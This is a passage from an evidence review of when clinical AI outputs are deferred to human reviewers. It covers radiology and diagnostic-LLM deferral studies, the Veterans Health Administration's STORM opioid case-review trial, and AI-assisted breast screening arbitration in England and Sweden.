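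The ordinary version was no more accurate than the AI tool alone. Both were right 92.0% of the time, while radiologists alone were right 91.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues then added a third choice, handing the case to a radiologist along with the AI output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with radiologists handling 38.2% of the cases. Radiologists who always saw the AI output were right only 92.3% of the time, so the gain came from choosing when to show it.

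This result is promising, but it is limited evidence that software can choose well for individual patients. The software did just as well when it knew only which finding was in question and had neither the image nor the AI output. It had apparently learned to assign some findings to the tool and others to radiologists, with or without help, which a hospital could do with a short written list. Because different radiologists had read different images, the researchers also had to merge the readings of up to ten radiologists into one average reader, whereas a hospital would send each case to an individual radiologist. On two larger datasets, the ordinary version beat both the tool and the radiologists, but there the researchers had simulated the AI tool and its influence on the readers.

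Hospital readers have different strengths, and they are not always available. *MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes glaucoma screening software that decides whether to defer a case and to whom. The software learns which kinds of error each of 12 experts tends to make, tracks who is available for each case, and avoids sending all the hard cases to the same person. If no expert is available, the AI tool's answer stands. That may be acceptable in a research design, but in a clinic it would allow people to act on a doubtful output just because nobody was free to review it.

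### Confident and wrong

A confidence threshold cannot separate errors made with high confidence from correct outputs that have the same score. If a tool gives 1,000 outputs a confidence score of 95%, and its scores are perfectly calibrated, 950 of those outputs are right and 50 are wrong. A threshold of 90% releases all 50 errors, while a threshold of 96% holds all 1,000 outputs for review. A reviewer who corrects 70% of the errors would then do net harm if they also changed more than 3.7% of the right outputs to wrong ones.

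Real confidence scores are often less reliable than that, especially on unfamiliar inputs, and Zhan calls confidence alone "a fragile triage signal". The 564 orthopaedic errors that were released had passed the confidence check and two others. Only a review of released outputs, such as an audit sample, would find errors like these.

Large language models make the problem worse, because it is not obvious how to measure their confidence. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, compared several methods. When they asked the model how sure it was, it rated more than 60% of its diagnoses at either 1.0 or 0.95, so a threshold meant to release the best half of the cases fell among many cases with the same score. They also calculated the probability the model assigned to the words of its own diagnosis,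 but this mostly reflects how natural the phrase sounds. In the half of cases that scored highest on this measure, 89.8% of the diagnoses were right, not much better than the 84.0% for all cases.

The model itself could also choose which cases to hand to a clinician. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three language models 50 synthetic patients, each with four levels of completeness in the case information. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all the information.

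Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's choices with what it did when it could only give a diagnosis or abstain. Having more options prevented 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of its 105 right ones. Losing most of these right diagnoses need not have harmed anyone, since a clinician might have reached them anyway. Still, those cases would have taken up a clinician's time, and the clinician could have gotten any of them wrong.

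### Asking whether the evidence is enough

Qiu and colleagues proposed a different signal in November 2026. Their system is a small language model that runs inside the hospital, takes a history, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. Before submitting the diagnosis, the software gives the same model only the history, examination, laboratory results and scans, with the diagnosis and its reasoning hidden. It prompts the model to rate whether this evidence is sufficient to support a diagnosis, on a five-level scale from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The software takes the probability the model assigns to each level, corrects for the model's bias towards some levels even when the input is blank, and averages the result into a score between 0 and 1. Hiding the reasoning prevents a persuasive explanation from inflating the score.

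For 551 patients with seven common acute conditions, the software released the half of its diagnoses with the highest scores, and 98.9% of those were right. Three of the model's 88 errors were among them. About 190 of the roughly 275 held diagnoses were also right, so review corrects more diagnoses than it spoils only if roughly 85c > 190s. Here c is the share of held errors the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right diagnoses the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If the reviewer corrects 70% of the errors, s has to stay below about 31%. This method releases far fewer errors than the orthopaedic one, but it requires more of the reviewer.

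Scoring the evidence also misses some confident errors, because the model can misread sufficient evidence. One patient had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder. The ultrasound showed the stones and a little fluid but not the usual thickening of the wall, and the model diagnosed biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without inflammation. The evidence score was high (0.853), so the software released the wrong diagnosis. When Qiu and colleagues ran the same consultation four more times, the model got it right every time. Repeating a consultation and holding the case if the answers disagree can therefore catch such errors, but it takes five times as much computing.

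Running the model repeatedly does not expose a mistake that it makes every time. Among 181 patients with liver cancer, 98.9% of the released diagnoses were right when the model could read the radiologists' conclusions. This fell to 94.5% when the researchers removed those conclusions and to 84.6% when they removed the imaging altogether. Several of the wrong diagnoses had high evidence scores and were the same in all five runs.

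Qiu and colleagues add a test the system must pass before a hospital lets it release any diagnoses. The hospital takes 120 to 300 of its past cases, decides in advance what share to release, and checks whether it can be reasonably sure that at least 95% of the released diagnoses would be right. If a single consultation fails this test, the hospital tries five. If that fails too, every case goes to a clinician. On a set of difficult cases from many specialties, only 55% of the diagnoses in the top half were right. No version of the system passed on these cases, even when the researchers replaced the small model with larger ones and lowered the requirement to 90%.

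The most useful part of this work is probably the idea that in some departments software perhaps should not choose cases at all. The evidence for the rest is still limited. The researchers used past records, and no clinician reviewed the held cases, so c and s are unknown here too.

### An experiment with 259 clinicians

Most research on deferral assumes that a clinician who receives a deferred case behaves as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine. Some of the same researchers had run the 2023 experiment with biased AI recommendations.

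The clinicians reviewed the cases of real past patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease), treated with steroids. A patient may have any combination of the three. For each patient, the clinician read the history and test results, looked at the chest X-ray, rated how likely each cause was, and chose the treatments.

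Jabbour and colleagues had each clinician judge nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, a real AI model gave each cause a score from 0 to 100, and in three of these patients at least one score was badly wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score, including the wrong ones. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores, but still saw the remaining scores.

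To make sure the second group understood the message, the researchers had these clinicians confirm, before continuing, that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. The researchers also made the deferral almost perfect. They knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold the 28 predictions, out of 135, on which the model did worst. It was right on only about 10% of these. No real system could choose this well, so any harm in this group came from how clinicians reacted to the message, not from badly chosen cases.

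On those 28 predictions, clinicians without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. They were right 50% of the time when they saw the wrong scores and 55% when they saw the deferral message, so deferral recovered part of the loss. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant.

The kinds of error changed more than the total. Without AI, clinicians gave a treatment in 40% of the cases where the patient did not need it. Wrong scores raised this to 55%, and deferral brought it back to 41%. Clinicians working without AI also failed to give 31% of the treatments that patients did need. This rose to 42% with deferral, a statistically significant increase and about the same as the 41% among clinicians who saw the wrong scores. Deferral reduced the overtreatment caused by wrong scores but not the undertreatment, which Jabbour and colleagues consider possibly more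 harmful in this condition.

The researchers also looked at subgroups. "Advanced practice" in the table means nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training than physicians.

| Group | Right decisions: no AI | Wrong scores shown | Deferral | Missed treatments: no AI | Wrong scores shown | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 62% | 50% | 55% | 31% | 41% | 42% |
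| Physicians | 62% | 52% | 54% | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| Advanced practice | 66% | 48% | 61% | 31% | 43% | 41% |
| Had used such tools before | 61% | 52% | 61% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Had not used them | 64% | 52% | 55% | 30% | 43% | 43% |

Wrong scores hurt the advanced practice clinicians most, and deferral helped them most, but missed treatments rose by about ten percentage points for both them and physicians. The clearest difference was between clinicians who had used decision-support tools at work and those who had not. Deferral completely restored the experienced group's accuracy and barely changed how many treatments they missed, while missed treatments in the other group rose by 13 points. Practice with the tools may not explain this difference, because the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians. There were also only 78 of them, and the researchers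 did not test any of the subgroup differences for statistical significance.

### Why silence from the software changed decisions

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the scores that remained on the screen may have drawn their attention. If the display gives a high score for heart failure and leaves pneumonia blank, heart failure comes to mind more easily, and the clinician may stop looking once it explains the breathlessness. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Clinicians did find the patients slightly harder to judge when the model deferred, with an average difficulty rating of 1.27 compared with 1.17 without AI.

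The second explanation would limit how far the result applies. CoDoC withholds everything about a deferred scan, so no other scores distract the reader. Jabbour and colleagues mention an earlier wildlife conservation experiment in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong AI advice. The simulated gains for CoDoC may therefore hold up better than the gains for tools that assess several conditions at once.

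The experiment has other weaknesses. Like the earlier experiments on wrong AI advice, it took place on a screen, and its estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 53% for missed treatments under deferral. The researchers had named diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome in advance but reported treatment decisions first, although both showed the same pattern. All the clinicians judged their three patients without AI before the other six, so tiredness or a growing reluctance to treat could have contributed to the rise in missed treatments, especially as the rise was almost the same in both groups. A third group that judged all nine patients without AI would have shown whether this happened.

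Even so, the result gives good reason to distrust simulations that use clinicians' unaided decisions. Such a simulation would have predicted that clinicians in this experiment would get 62% of the deferred decisions right, but they got 55% right. It would also have missed the shift towards undertreatment.

### What a hold message should say

The message "The model defers to you" tells clinicians that they have to decide, but not why the score is missing or what could go wrong. A better message about a breathless patient might read: "Pneumonia: not assessed, because the X-ray is too blurred. The patient may still have pneumonia and need antibiotics." This names the condition, explains why the score is missing, and warns against the error that became more common in the experiment.

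However, better wording may not be enough. The clinicians had read and confirmed a clear explanation of the message. They also had to rate the likelihood of all three causes for every patient, so they could not skip the one without a score. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training on what a deferral means. Based on the subgroup results, training may matter most for clinicians new to such tools.

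The message also has to fit the kind of hold. Mr Osei's cardiologist could see the 62% she was reviewing, but these clinicians saw no score for the withheld condition. Showing the output lets the reviewer check it but risks automation bias. Hiding it avoids that risk, but the reviewer may draw conclusions from the missing score. The chest X-ray results suggest that the better choice may depend on the finding.

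A hospital could instead hide all of a patient's scores whenever one of them is doubtful, so that no condition looks less likely than the others just because its score is missing. That would also hide many good predictions. In the experiment, the model made 69 predictions for the 23 patients who had at least one withheld, and 41 of those 69 were mostly right.

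## Opioid safety at the US Veterans Health Administration: case reviews ordered by a risk score

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces, uses a risk score to look for patients in danger, whereas deferral software looks for doubtful outputs. In 2018 the VHA began requiring teams of clinicians to review the cases of patients on opioid painkillers whose scores were very high. It then extended the requirement to more patients, with centres making the change at different times in random order. This let researchers compare, in live care, patients whose cases required a review with similar patients whose cases did not.

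The number of veterans receiving opioids from VHA rose from 651,000 in 2001 to about 1.1 million in 2013 (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019, *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*). Veterans, particularly those on opioids, have overdoses and suicide-related events at roughly twice the rate of the general population, according to AHRQ's profile of the programme.

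### What the score predicts

The Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates the chance that a patient will have an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. It draws on the patient's medical record, including age and other demographics, earlier overdoses, prescriptions, mental illness, substance use and physical disease. The developers built the model on the records of 1,135,601 patients, almost everyone with a VHA opioid prescription in 2010 (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*).

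The software recalculates the scores every night and shows them on a dashboard. For each patient, clinicians see a percentage and a category (low, medium, high or very high). They also see the risk factors behind the score, the safety measures already in place, and any upcoming appointments. A clinician can see on one screen, for example, that a veteran on high doses has overdosed before and has no naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose.

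At first, "very high" meant a predicted risk above 16.56%, the cut-off for the top 1% of patients nationally. By the model's estimate, about five in six patients just above that cut-off will have no event within the year. A STORM team can accept that the risk is real and still decide that the patient's care needs no change.

### Whether prescriptions had to wait

VHA Notice 2018-08, issued in March 2018, required each medical centre to set up an interdisciplinary team to review every very-high-risk patient. The team had to look at the patient's risk of serious adverse events, their prescriptions and the safety measures in place, and document the review in the medical record. Chinman and colleagues explain that reviewers could also consult other data, such as state databases of controlled drugs, before deciding whether the patient needed something more.

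Researchers later counted ten kinds of safety measure: a naloxone kit, written consent to opioid treatment, timely follow-up, a drug screen, a check of the state database, a psychosocial assessment, psychosocial treatment, a suicide safety plan, treatment for substance use, and medication for addiction.

Clinicians do not appear to have had to wait for the team's review before prescribing. VHA's *National Pain Newsletter* (2018) summarised the new rules as two separate duties. The team had to review all very-high-risk patients and recommend improvements to their care. Clinicians had to check STORM before starting a patient on opioids, as a 2016 law required. Only the second duty comes before a prescription, and the prescriber does the checking. The newsletter mentions no rule that a new prescription or a refill must wait for the team.

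Most prescriptions cannot have waited for a review. Patients were on the review list because they had an active opioid prescription, and most of those in the trial had no recorded review in the following four months. VHA's programme thus flagged patients, assigned a team to review their cases and recorded the reviews, but it did not hold prescriptions until a review was done.

A good argument against a hold here is that a patient who has taken opioids for years may go into withdrawal if a refill is late. The same newsletter warned against reducing doses faster than a veteran can cope with, and one VHA physician recommended reducing them by 5% to 20% at a time. Without a hold, however, a dangerous combination of drugs can continue for as long as the case is in the queue.

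### Moving the threshold at random

*Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, by Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, reports the main trial, which covered all 140 VHA medical centres. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which every centre eventually makes the same change, at a randomly assigned time. In April 2018, all the centres had to review only the top 1% of patients by risk score. In February 2019, VHA lowered the cut-off to 6.09%, which marked the top 5%, at 70 randomly chosen centres. The other 70 followed in August.

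A hypothetical veteran with a predicted risk of 9% would not have been labelled "very high" risk at any centre in January 2019. In March she would have had that label at half of the centres, although nothing about her had changed. VHA changed the labelling without telling the centres, so staff just saw more patients with that label on the dashboard.

The trial included 44,042 patients whose risk scores were in the top 5% but not the top 1%. Of these, 32,197 entered before their centre's switch and 11,845 after it. The researchers followed each patient for up to 127 days. Staff in both groups could use the dashboard, so the trial tested the label and the order to review, not the score itself. The trial left out the top 1%, whom every centre had to review throughout, so it had no comparison group for the patients VHA considered most in need of a review.

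In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that the outcome was less common under the mandate.

| Outcome | No mandate | Mandate | Raw odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | 9.72 | 5.13 (3.64 to 7.23) |
| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | 1.04 | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.94) |
| Any serious adverse event | About 12% | About 12% | 1.00 | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13) |
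| Opioid overdose | 1.02% | 1.01% | 0.99 | 1.18 (0.81 to 1.73) |
| Suicide-related event | 0.70% | 0.97% | 1.39 | 0.59 (0.33 to 1.05) |

The mandate led to more reviews, but seven in ten patients who should have had one did not get it within the follow-up period. Patients under the mandate also received an average of 0.5 more of the ten safety measures after adjustment.

Recorded adverse events did not change. Strombotne and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have brought patients into more contact with VHA doctors, who then recorded more of their falls and overdoses, hiding a benefit. Four months may also be too short for addiction treatment or better pain care to show results. Both explanations are reasonable, but the trial offers no way to check them.

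### Fewer deaths, but only after adjustment

The lower odds of death are the trial's most striking result, but they need confirmation from another trial because the researchers did not set out to test for them. The trial's plan in the ISRCTN registry lists adverse events as the primary outcome. The researchers added deaths after the trial had begun and labelled that analysis exploratory. They had a sound reason to add them, since VHA learns of nearly all deaths but only of those adverse events that its own staff record. However, the trial would be hard to repeat.

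The result also depends on the statistical model. In the raw figures, a slightly higher share of patients died under the mandate (6.9% against 6.7%). The odds ratio for death fell from 1.04 to 0.78 only after the researchers adjusted for the month, the medical centre, and patients' characteristics and illnesses. Adjustment changed the result for suicide-related events even more. They were significantly more common under the mandate in the raw figures and less common in the adjusted ones, though the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

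The comparison needs adjustment because the mandated patients in a stepped-wedge trial come later, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the mandate. The raw comparison was also biased against the mandate because the researchers stopped following comparison patients if their centre switched before the 127 days were up. This left less time to count their deaths. Many comparison patients were also already in the risk range on the first day of the trial, while the mandated patients had newly entered it, perhaps after a hospital stay or some other crisis.

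The adjusted figure is therefore better, but it depends on the model having corrected for all this by the right amount. The main results give only the raw and fully adjusted figures, so it is hard to tell which adjustment caused the difference between them.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Strombotne and colleagues compare it to that of common heart drugs, but a rough calculation suggests that it would have to be much larger among the patients who had a review. Of the mandated patients, 6.9% died. If the adjusted odds ratio is right, about 8.7% would have died without the mandate, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. But the mandate raised the share of patients with a completed review by only about 26 points. If the whole benefit came from those extra reviews, they prevented one death for every 14 patients reviewed. If those patients were at average risk, the reviews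 would have prevented about four-fifths of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred among them.

That is hard to believe when the reviews led to perhaps two extra safety measures per patient, especially as about a fifth of the patients had heart failure and some had advanced cancer. At the weak end of the confidence interval, the reviews would have prevented about a quarter of the deaths, which is more plausible. The label may also have helped patients who never had a formal review, if prescribers who saw "very high" on the dashboard took more care. The trial did not separate these effects or report causes of death.

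### More deaths after a new diagnosis of addiction

A second analysis of the same trial suggests the opposite. Rastegar's *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids* summarises its results for 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder (opioid addiction) during the trial. Of these, 19,321 were diagnosed while their centre had to review only the top 1%, and 8,930 after it had moved to the top 5%.

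Overall, 1.4% of these patients died within 90 days. After adjustment, the odds of death were 1.74 times as high at centres with the wider mandate (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.87). That would mean roughly 20 deaths per 1,000 patients rather than 11. The interval only just excludes no effect, and serious adverse events did not change significantly, but an increase in deaths among patients the programme is meant to protect is still a serious warning.

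Rastegar suggests two explanations. Clinicians may have stopped opioids or cut doses too quickly after the diagnosis, or centres may have had too little to offer patients who had just learned they were addicted. The first explanation is based on patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none afterwards. Their odds of death were 5.87 times as high under the wider mandate, though the interval was very wide (1.85 to 18.58).

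This figure is hard to interpret. The researchers did not plan the comparison in advance, and a patient who dies a week after diagnosis is unlikely to have had another prescription, so the group includes many early deaths whatever the cause. That was true both before and after centres switched, so it does not explain the difference, but it does make it harder to conclude that stopping opioids was responsible.

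The second explanation fits how the researchers grouped patients. They used the centre's status on the day of diagnosis, so a patient could count as under the wider mandate without ever having been on the review list. If the longer list took up staff time, patients who were not on it may have received less attention. VHA's newsletter had told clinicians that they must hand these patients over directly to treatment with medication, but that requirement alone could not make appointments available.

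A third analysis casts doubt on whether the reviews generally led clinicians to stop opioids. In *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, Li, Barr and colleagues (2023) studied 10,685 patients on long-term opioids in the same trial, all in the top 1% to 5% of risk. Overall, 29.1% stopped opioids and 9.5% died. The mandate lowered the probability of stopping by 11.2 percentage points and of dying by 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6).

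Li and colleagues suggest that keeping patients in care while improving their pain treatment may be what protects them. Both findings could be true, since a team might advise against stopping opioids for a veteran who has taken them steadily for ten years, while another prescriber stops them at once for a patient newly diagnosed with addiction. However, Li and colleagues used the same trial and the same range of risk scores as the main analysis, so the lower death rate they found does not independently confirm that the mandate saved lives.

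Together, the three analyses suggest that mandatory review helped some high-risk patients and may have harmed others. A health system copying the programme should count deaths among all its opioid patients, including those the score does not flag.

### The centres that got a warning

VHA also tested whether warning centres of consequences would get more reviews done. Half of the 140 centres, again picked at random, received a notice warning that if they completed fewer than 97% of the required reviews within six months, they would have to write an action plan and accept outside coaching and extra oversight from the national office. The other half received the same notice without the warning. PEPReC, a VHA policy research centre, had included a "consequence of failure" in a draft of the memo in 2017.

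In *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022) expected fewer deaths and adverse events at the centres that received a warning, but found no difference. Patients at the centres without a warning were significantly more likely to have a case review than those at the warned centres.

Rogal, Chinman and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout*, found a similar pattern in the early months. They surveyed the staff member responsible for the reviews at each centre and had usable data from 89 centres. Between July and September 2018, when the list still covered only the top 1%, 30% of the unwarned centres reached the 97% target, compared with 11% of the warned ones. Typical completion rates were 78% without the warning and 71% with it, a difference that could easily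 be due to chance. There is therefore stronger evidence that the warning failed to raise completion than that it lowered it.

Rogal and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Staff may have seen "additional oversight" as a threat, which can weaken motivation. The two versions of the notice may have been too similar, or six months may have been too short for a centre to organise its reviews. Some regional managers also imposed their own oversight on all their centres, including those that had received no warning, which would have made the comparison less clear.

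The 97% target was a crude measure because it counted every completed review equally, whether hurried or careful.

### What went with more completed reviews

Rogal and colleagues asked about 68 ways of getting the reviews done, and the typical centre had used 23 of them. Using more of them did not go with a higher completion rate. Four did, after adjustment for differences between centres and respondents:

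| What the centre did | Difference in completion rate |
|---|---|
| Monitored the reviews regularly and adjusted the process | 40% higher |
| Took part in regular groups to share lessons | 32% higher |
| Adapted the process to local needs but kept its core | 28% higher |
| Held an initial training session | 23% higher |

About three of the 68 tests would look significant by chance alone, so the results suggest methods that might help but don't prove that they work, as Rogal and colleagues acknowledge. Completion was also 40% higher at centres where more staff had previously had one-to-one training on pain and opioids, usually from a clinical pharmacist. VHA had threatened to require an action plan from centres that fell short, but centres that wrote a formal implementation plan completed somewhat fewer reviews, though this difference was not statistically significant.

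*Tracking the randomized rollout of a Veterans Affairs opioid risk management tool* (McCarthy, Chinman and colleagues, 2022) drew on interviews with staff from 39 centres. Lack of time to complete reviews was a barrier almost everywhere. Staff also had too little information about the task and too little feedback on how it was going. Engaged leaders made the work easier. The interviews showed no significant differences between centres with and without the warning.

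Clinical work may partly explain why time was short. In the survey, 19 of the 89 people in charge of reviews at their centres also saw patients for 31 to 40 hours a week. This was just about manageable in mid-2018, because the typical centre had only 18 patients to review. Lowering the cut-off then added an average of about 85 patients per centre by November 2019. Strombotne and colleagues report that the expansion strained clinicians and led many centres to streamline their reviews.

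The two completion figures, a median of 71% of patients in 2018 and 29.8% in the trial, are not directly comparable because the researchers measured them differently and in different patients. But one would expect such a gap when a list grows much faster than the team reviewing it. Without more staff, a longer list may also make the patients at the top wait longer.

### STORM in 2025 and 2026

VHA updated the original notice in 2019, while the trial was still running. Its parent department, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), still lists STORM among its AI tools. VA released its 2025 inventory of AI uses in January 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *VA Lists Suicide Prevention, EHR Applications in AI Inventory*. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, counts 107 health and medical uses that VA has deployed or is piloting, including STORM. STORM's listing does not show how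 many flagged patients now get a review, or how soon.

STORM has much better evidence behind it than NarxCare, its best-known commercial counterpart. STORM's developers defined what clinicians should do with a high score, and researchers then tested this approach in a randomised trial. NarxCare calculates an overdose risk score from state prescription databases and was in use in all 50 states by 2023, but McElfresh and colleagues found that nobody had tested its effect on patients. They warn that a pharmacist who sees a falsely high score may refuse to fill a prescription.

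By 2023 the developers had updated the model only once, with data from 2014 and 2015, and McElfresh and colleagues called for a new evaluation with recent records. The model's predictions were also less accurate for veterans who are older, non-white or female, so review teams may miss more high-risk patients in these groups. The developers had found this gap themselves and were working to reduce it.

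## Breast screening: panels that decide when AI and radiologists disagree

Many European breast screening programmes held disputed cases for review long before they used AI. If two readers disagree about a woman's mammogram, the programme waits for a panel to review the images and decide whether to call her back for tests. The VHA had to create review teams for STORM and find time for their work, but these panels were already routine. Researchers could therefore add an AI tool to an existing case review and see what the reviewers did with its output.

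### Two readers and a panel

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers, mostly radiologists or specially trained radiographers, look at each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Arbitration, also called consensus discussion, is the step in which readers settle a disputed or suspicious scan. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) describe the two main versions in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall. In Germany, one suspicious reading is enough to bring both readers and a head radiologist together, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography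 screening*.

The second reader finds cancers the first misses. In Danish data from *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, the first reader alone found 63.5% of cancers, while the whole process found 74.0%. The panel's main job is to remove false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* describes a study by Healy and colleagues in which consensus review lowered recall rates without affecting cancer detection.

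All this takes a lot of expert time, most of it spent on normal scans, and the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. In the US, one radiologist normally reads each scan, so there is no disagreement for a panel to settle.

An AI tool can take several places in this process:

| Place of the AI tool | What happens to a scan | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | One person and the AI tool read it, and a panel settles disputes | AIMS, England |
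| Third reader | Two radiologists and the AI tool read it, and any flag sends it to a panel | ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden |
| Prompt after a normal reading | A radiologist who calls it normal gets an alert if the AI tool rates it as highly suspicious | PRAIM, Germany |
| Sorting | The AI score decides whether one radiologist reads it or two | MASAI, Sweden |
| Filter | If the AI tool rates it as low risk, no radiologist reads it | AITIC, Spain |

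### AI as the second reader at two London centres

Warren and colleagues ran the AIMS study (Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening) on old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. They knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. They excluded about 9% of the women, leaving 45,602, mainly because Google's AI tool cannot handle breast implants or sets without exactly four images.

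The researchers compared two ways of reading the same scans. The human arm used the two readers' original decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI tool's. Cases that needed arbitration under a centre's rules went to a new panel of two, drawn from 22 experienced NHS readers. The panels settled 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, but all watched a short training video and went through 100 practice cases with the answers.

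Using real panels was the important advance, because earlier studies had mostly simulated them. In a companion study of the same software, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader and predicted a 17.7% rise in cancer detection. But with real panels, the two arms of AIMS detected cancer at almost the same rate.

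After arbitration, the AI arm had caught 49.2% of the cancers and the human arm 48.0%. The AI arm also correctly cleared 96.8% of the women without cancer, compared with 96.5% in the human arm. Both results were noninferior, which here means the researchers could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points. The detection figures look low because they include interval cancers, which women discover between screenings, and cancers found at the next screening three years later. The original screening had not led to a diagnosis in any of these women, although one of the readers had flagged some of them, and in others the cancer may not yet have been visible.

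The next table shows the share of women each arm would have recalled, except the last row, which shows the share it would have cleared. "Before" means that one reader's flag was enough for a recall.

| Group of women | Human arm: before panel | After panel | AI arm: before panel | After panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
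| Cancer found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| No cancer, correctly cleared (44,879) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The two middle rows show that the panels removed most of the AI tool's main advantage, which was the chance to find these cancers earlier. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 124 of the 371 women whose cancers came to light later, compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, the numbers were 31 and 21.

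The AI arm needed half as many readings, or 46% fewer once the scans that the AI tool cannot handle are counted. But arbitrations rose by 53%, and at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements they more than doubled, from 891 to 2,158. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading. Under the same assumption, their published counts give a smaller saving of about a third. Either way, a programme that replaces its second reader with AI has to find more time for panels, which often need its most experienced staff.

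### Ninety-three cancers that the panels turned down

The panel overruled the AI tool's recommendation to recall 93 women who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. Most of these cases were hard to confirm at the time. The original screening had found only 13 of the cancers, while 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening.

The AI tool had also often marked the wrong place. Expert readers outside the study had recorded where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these women, none of the tool's marks was on the cancer, so the panel examined harmless tissue and judged it harmless. In another 20, one mark was on the cancer but others were not. Four women had more than one cancer, and the tool had marked one and missed another. In the remaining 24, the tool marked only the cancer.

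Those 24 are the most likely examples of under-reliance. Even for these, the software only drew a box around the suspicious area and gave no score or reason, so the panel could not tell a mark that barely passed the threshold from one far above it.

Earlier mammograms probably played a part too. About 75% of the 93 women had one on file, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. A radiologist who sees the same shadow in a scan from three years ago has good reason to think it harmless. The AI tool does not use earlier scans, and the readers knew this. In a later survey, 12 of 21 readers said they found the tool unreliable in cases with earlier scans. Twelve also complained that it flagged too many calcifications, which are small, usually harmless calcium deposits.

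The panels also saw far more false alarms than cancers, as 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer. When the AI tool recommended recalling a woman without cancer, the panels correctly overruled it in 2,307 of 3,124 cases.

The panels easily met the condition that a reviewer must correct more outputs than they spoil, preventing about 25 needless recalls for each cancer they turned down. This count alone does not show that they did more good than harm, because a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall. However, in the AI arm as a whole, the panels recalled about four women without cancer for every one with it. A programme that accepted every AI recall would add many more needless recalls than that for each extra cancer, and in nearly half of the women whose cancer could be located, the tests would have started from a mark in the wrong place.

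Warren and colleagues suggest that the software should use earlier scans, show a confidence level for each mark and give the type of finding. They also suggest telling readers afterwards which flags turned out to be cancer. That seems especially useful, because a panel that never hears about the cancers it dismissed cannot learn which marks deserve more trust.

One limit of AIMS is that the panels knew their decisions would not affect any patient. The comparison also favours the human arm for cancers found at the original screening, because a human reader had flagged every one of them at the time.

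### The Stockholm panels and flags from AI alone

In ScreenTrustCAD, which used live patients, two radiologists and an AI tool made by Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at one Stockholm hospital from April 2021 to June 2022, without seeing each other's results. A flag from any of the three sent the scan to a consensus discussion between two radiologists (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). These two could see the AI tool's score and marks, and were not necessarily the radiologists who had first read the scan.

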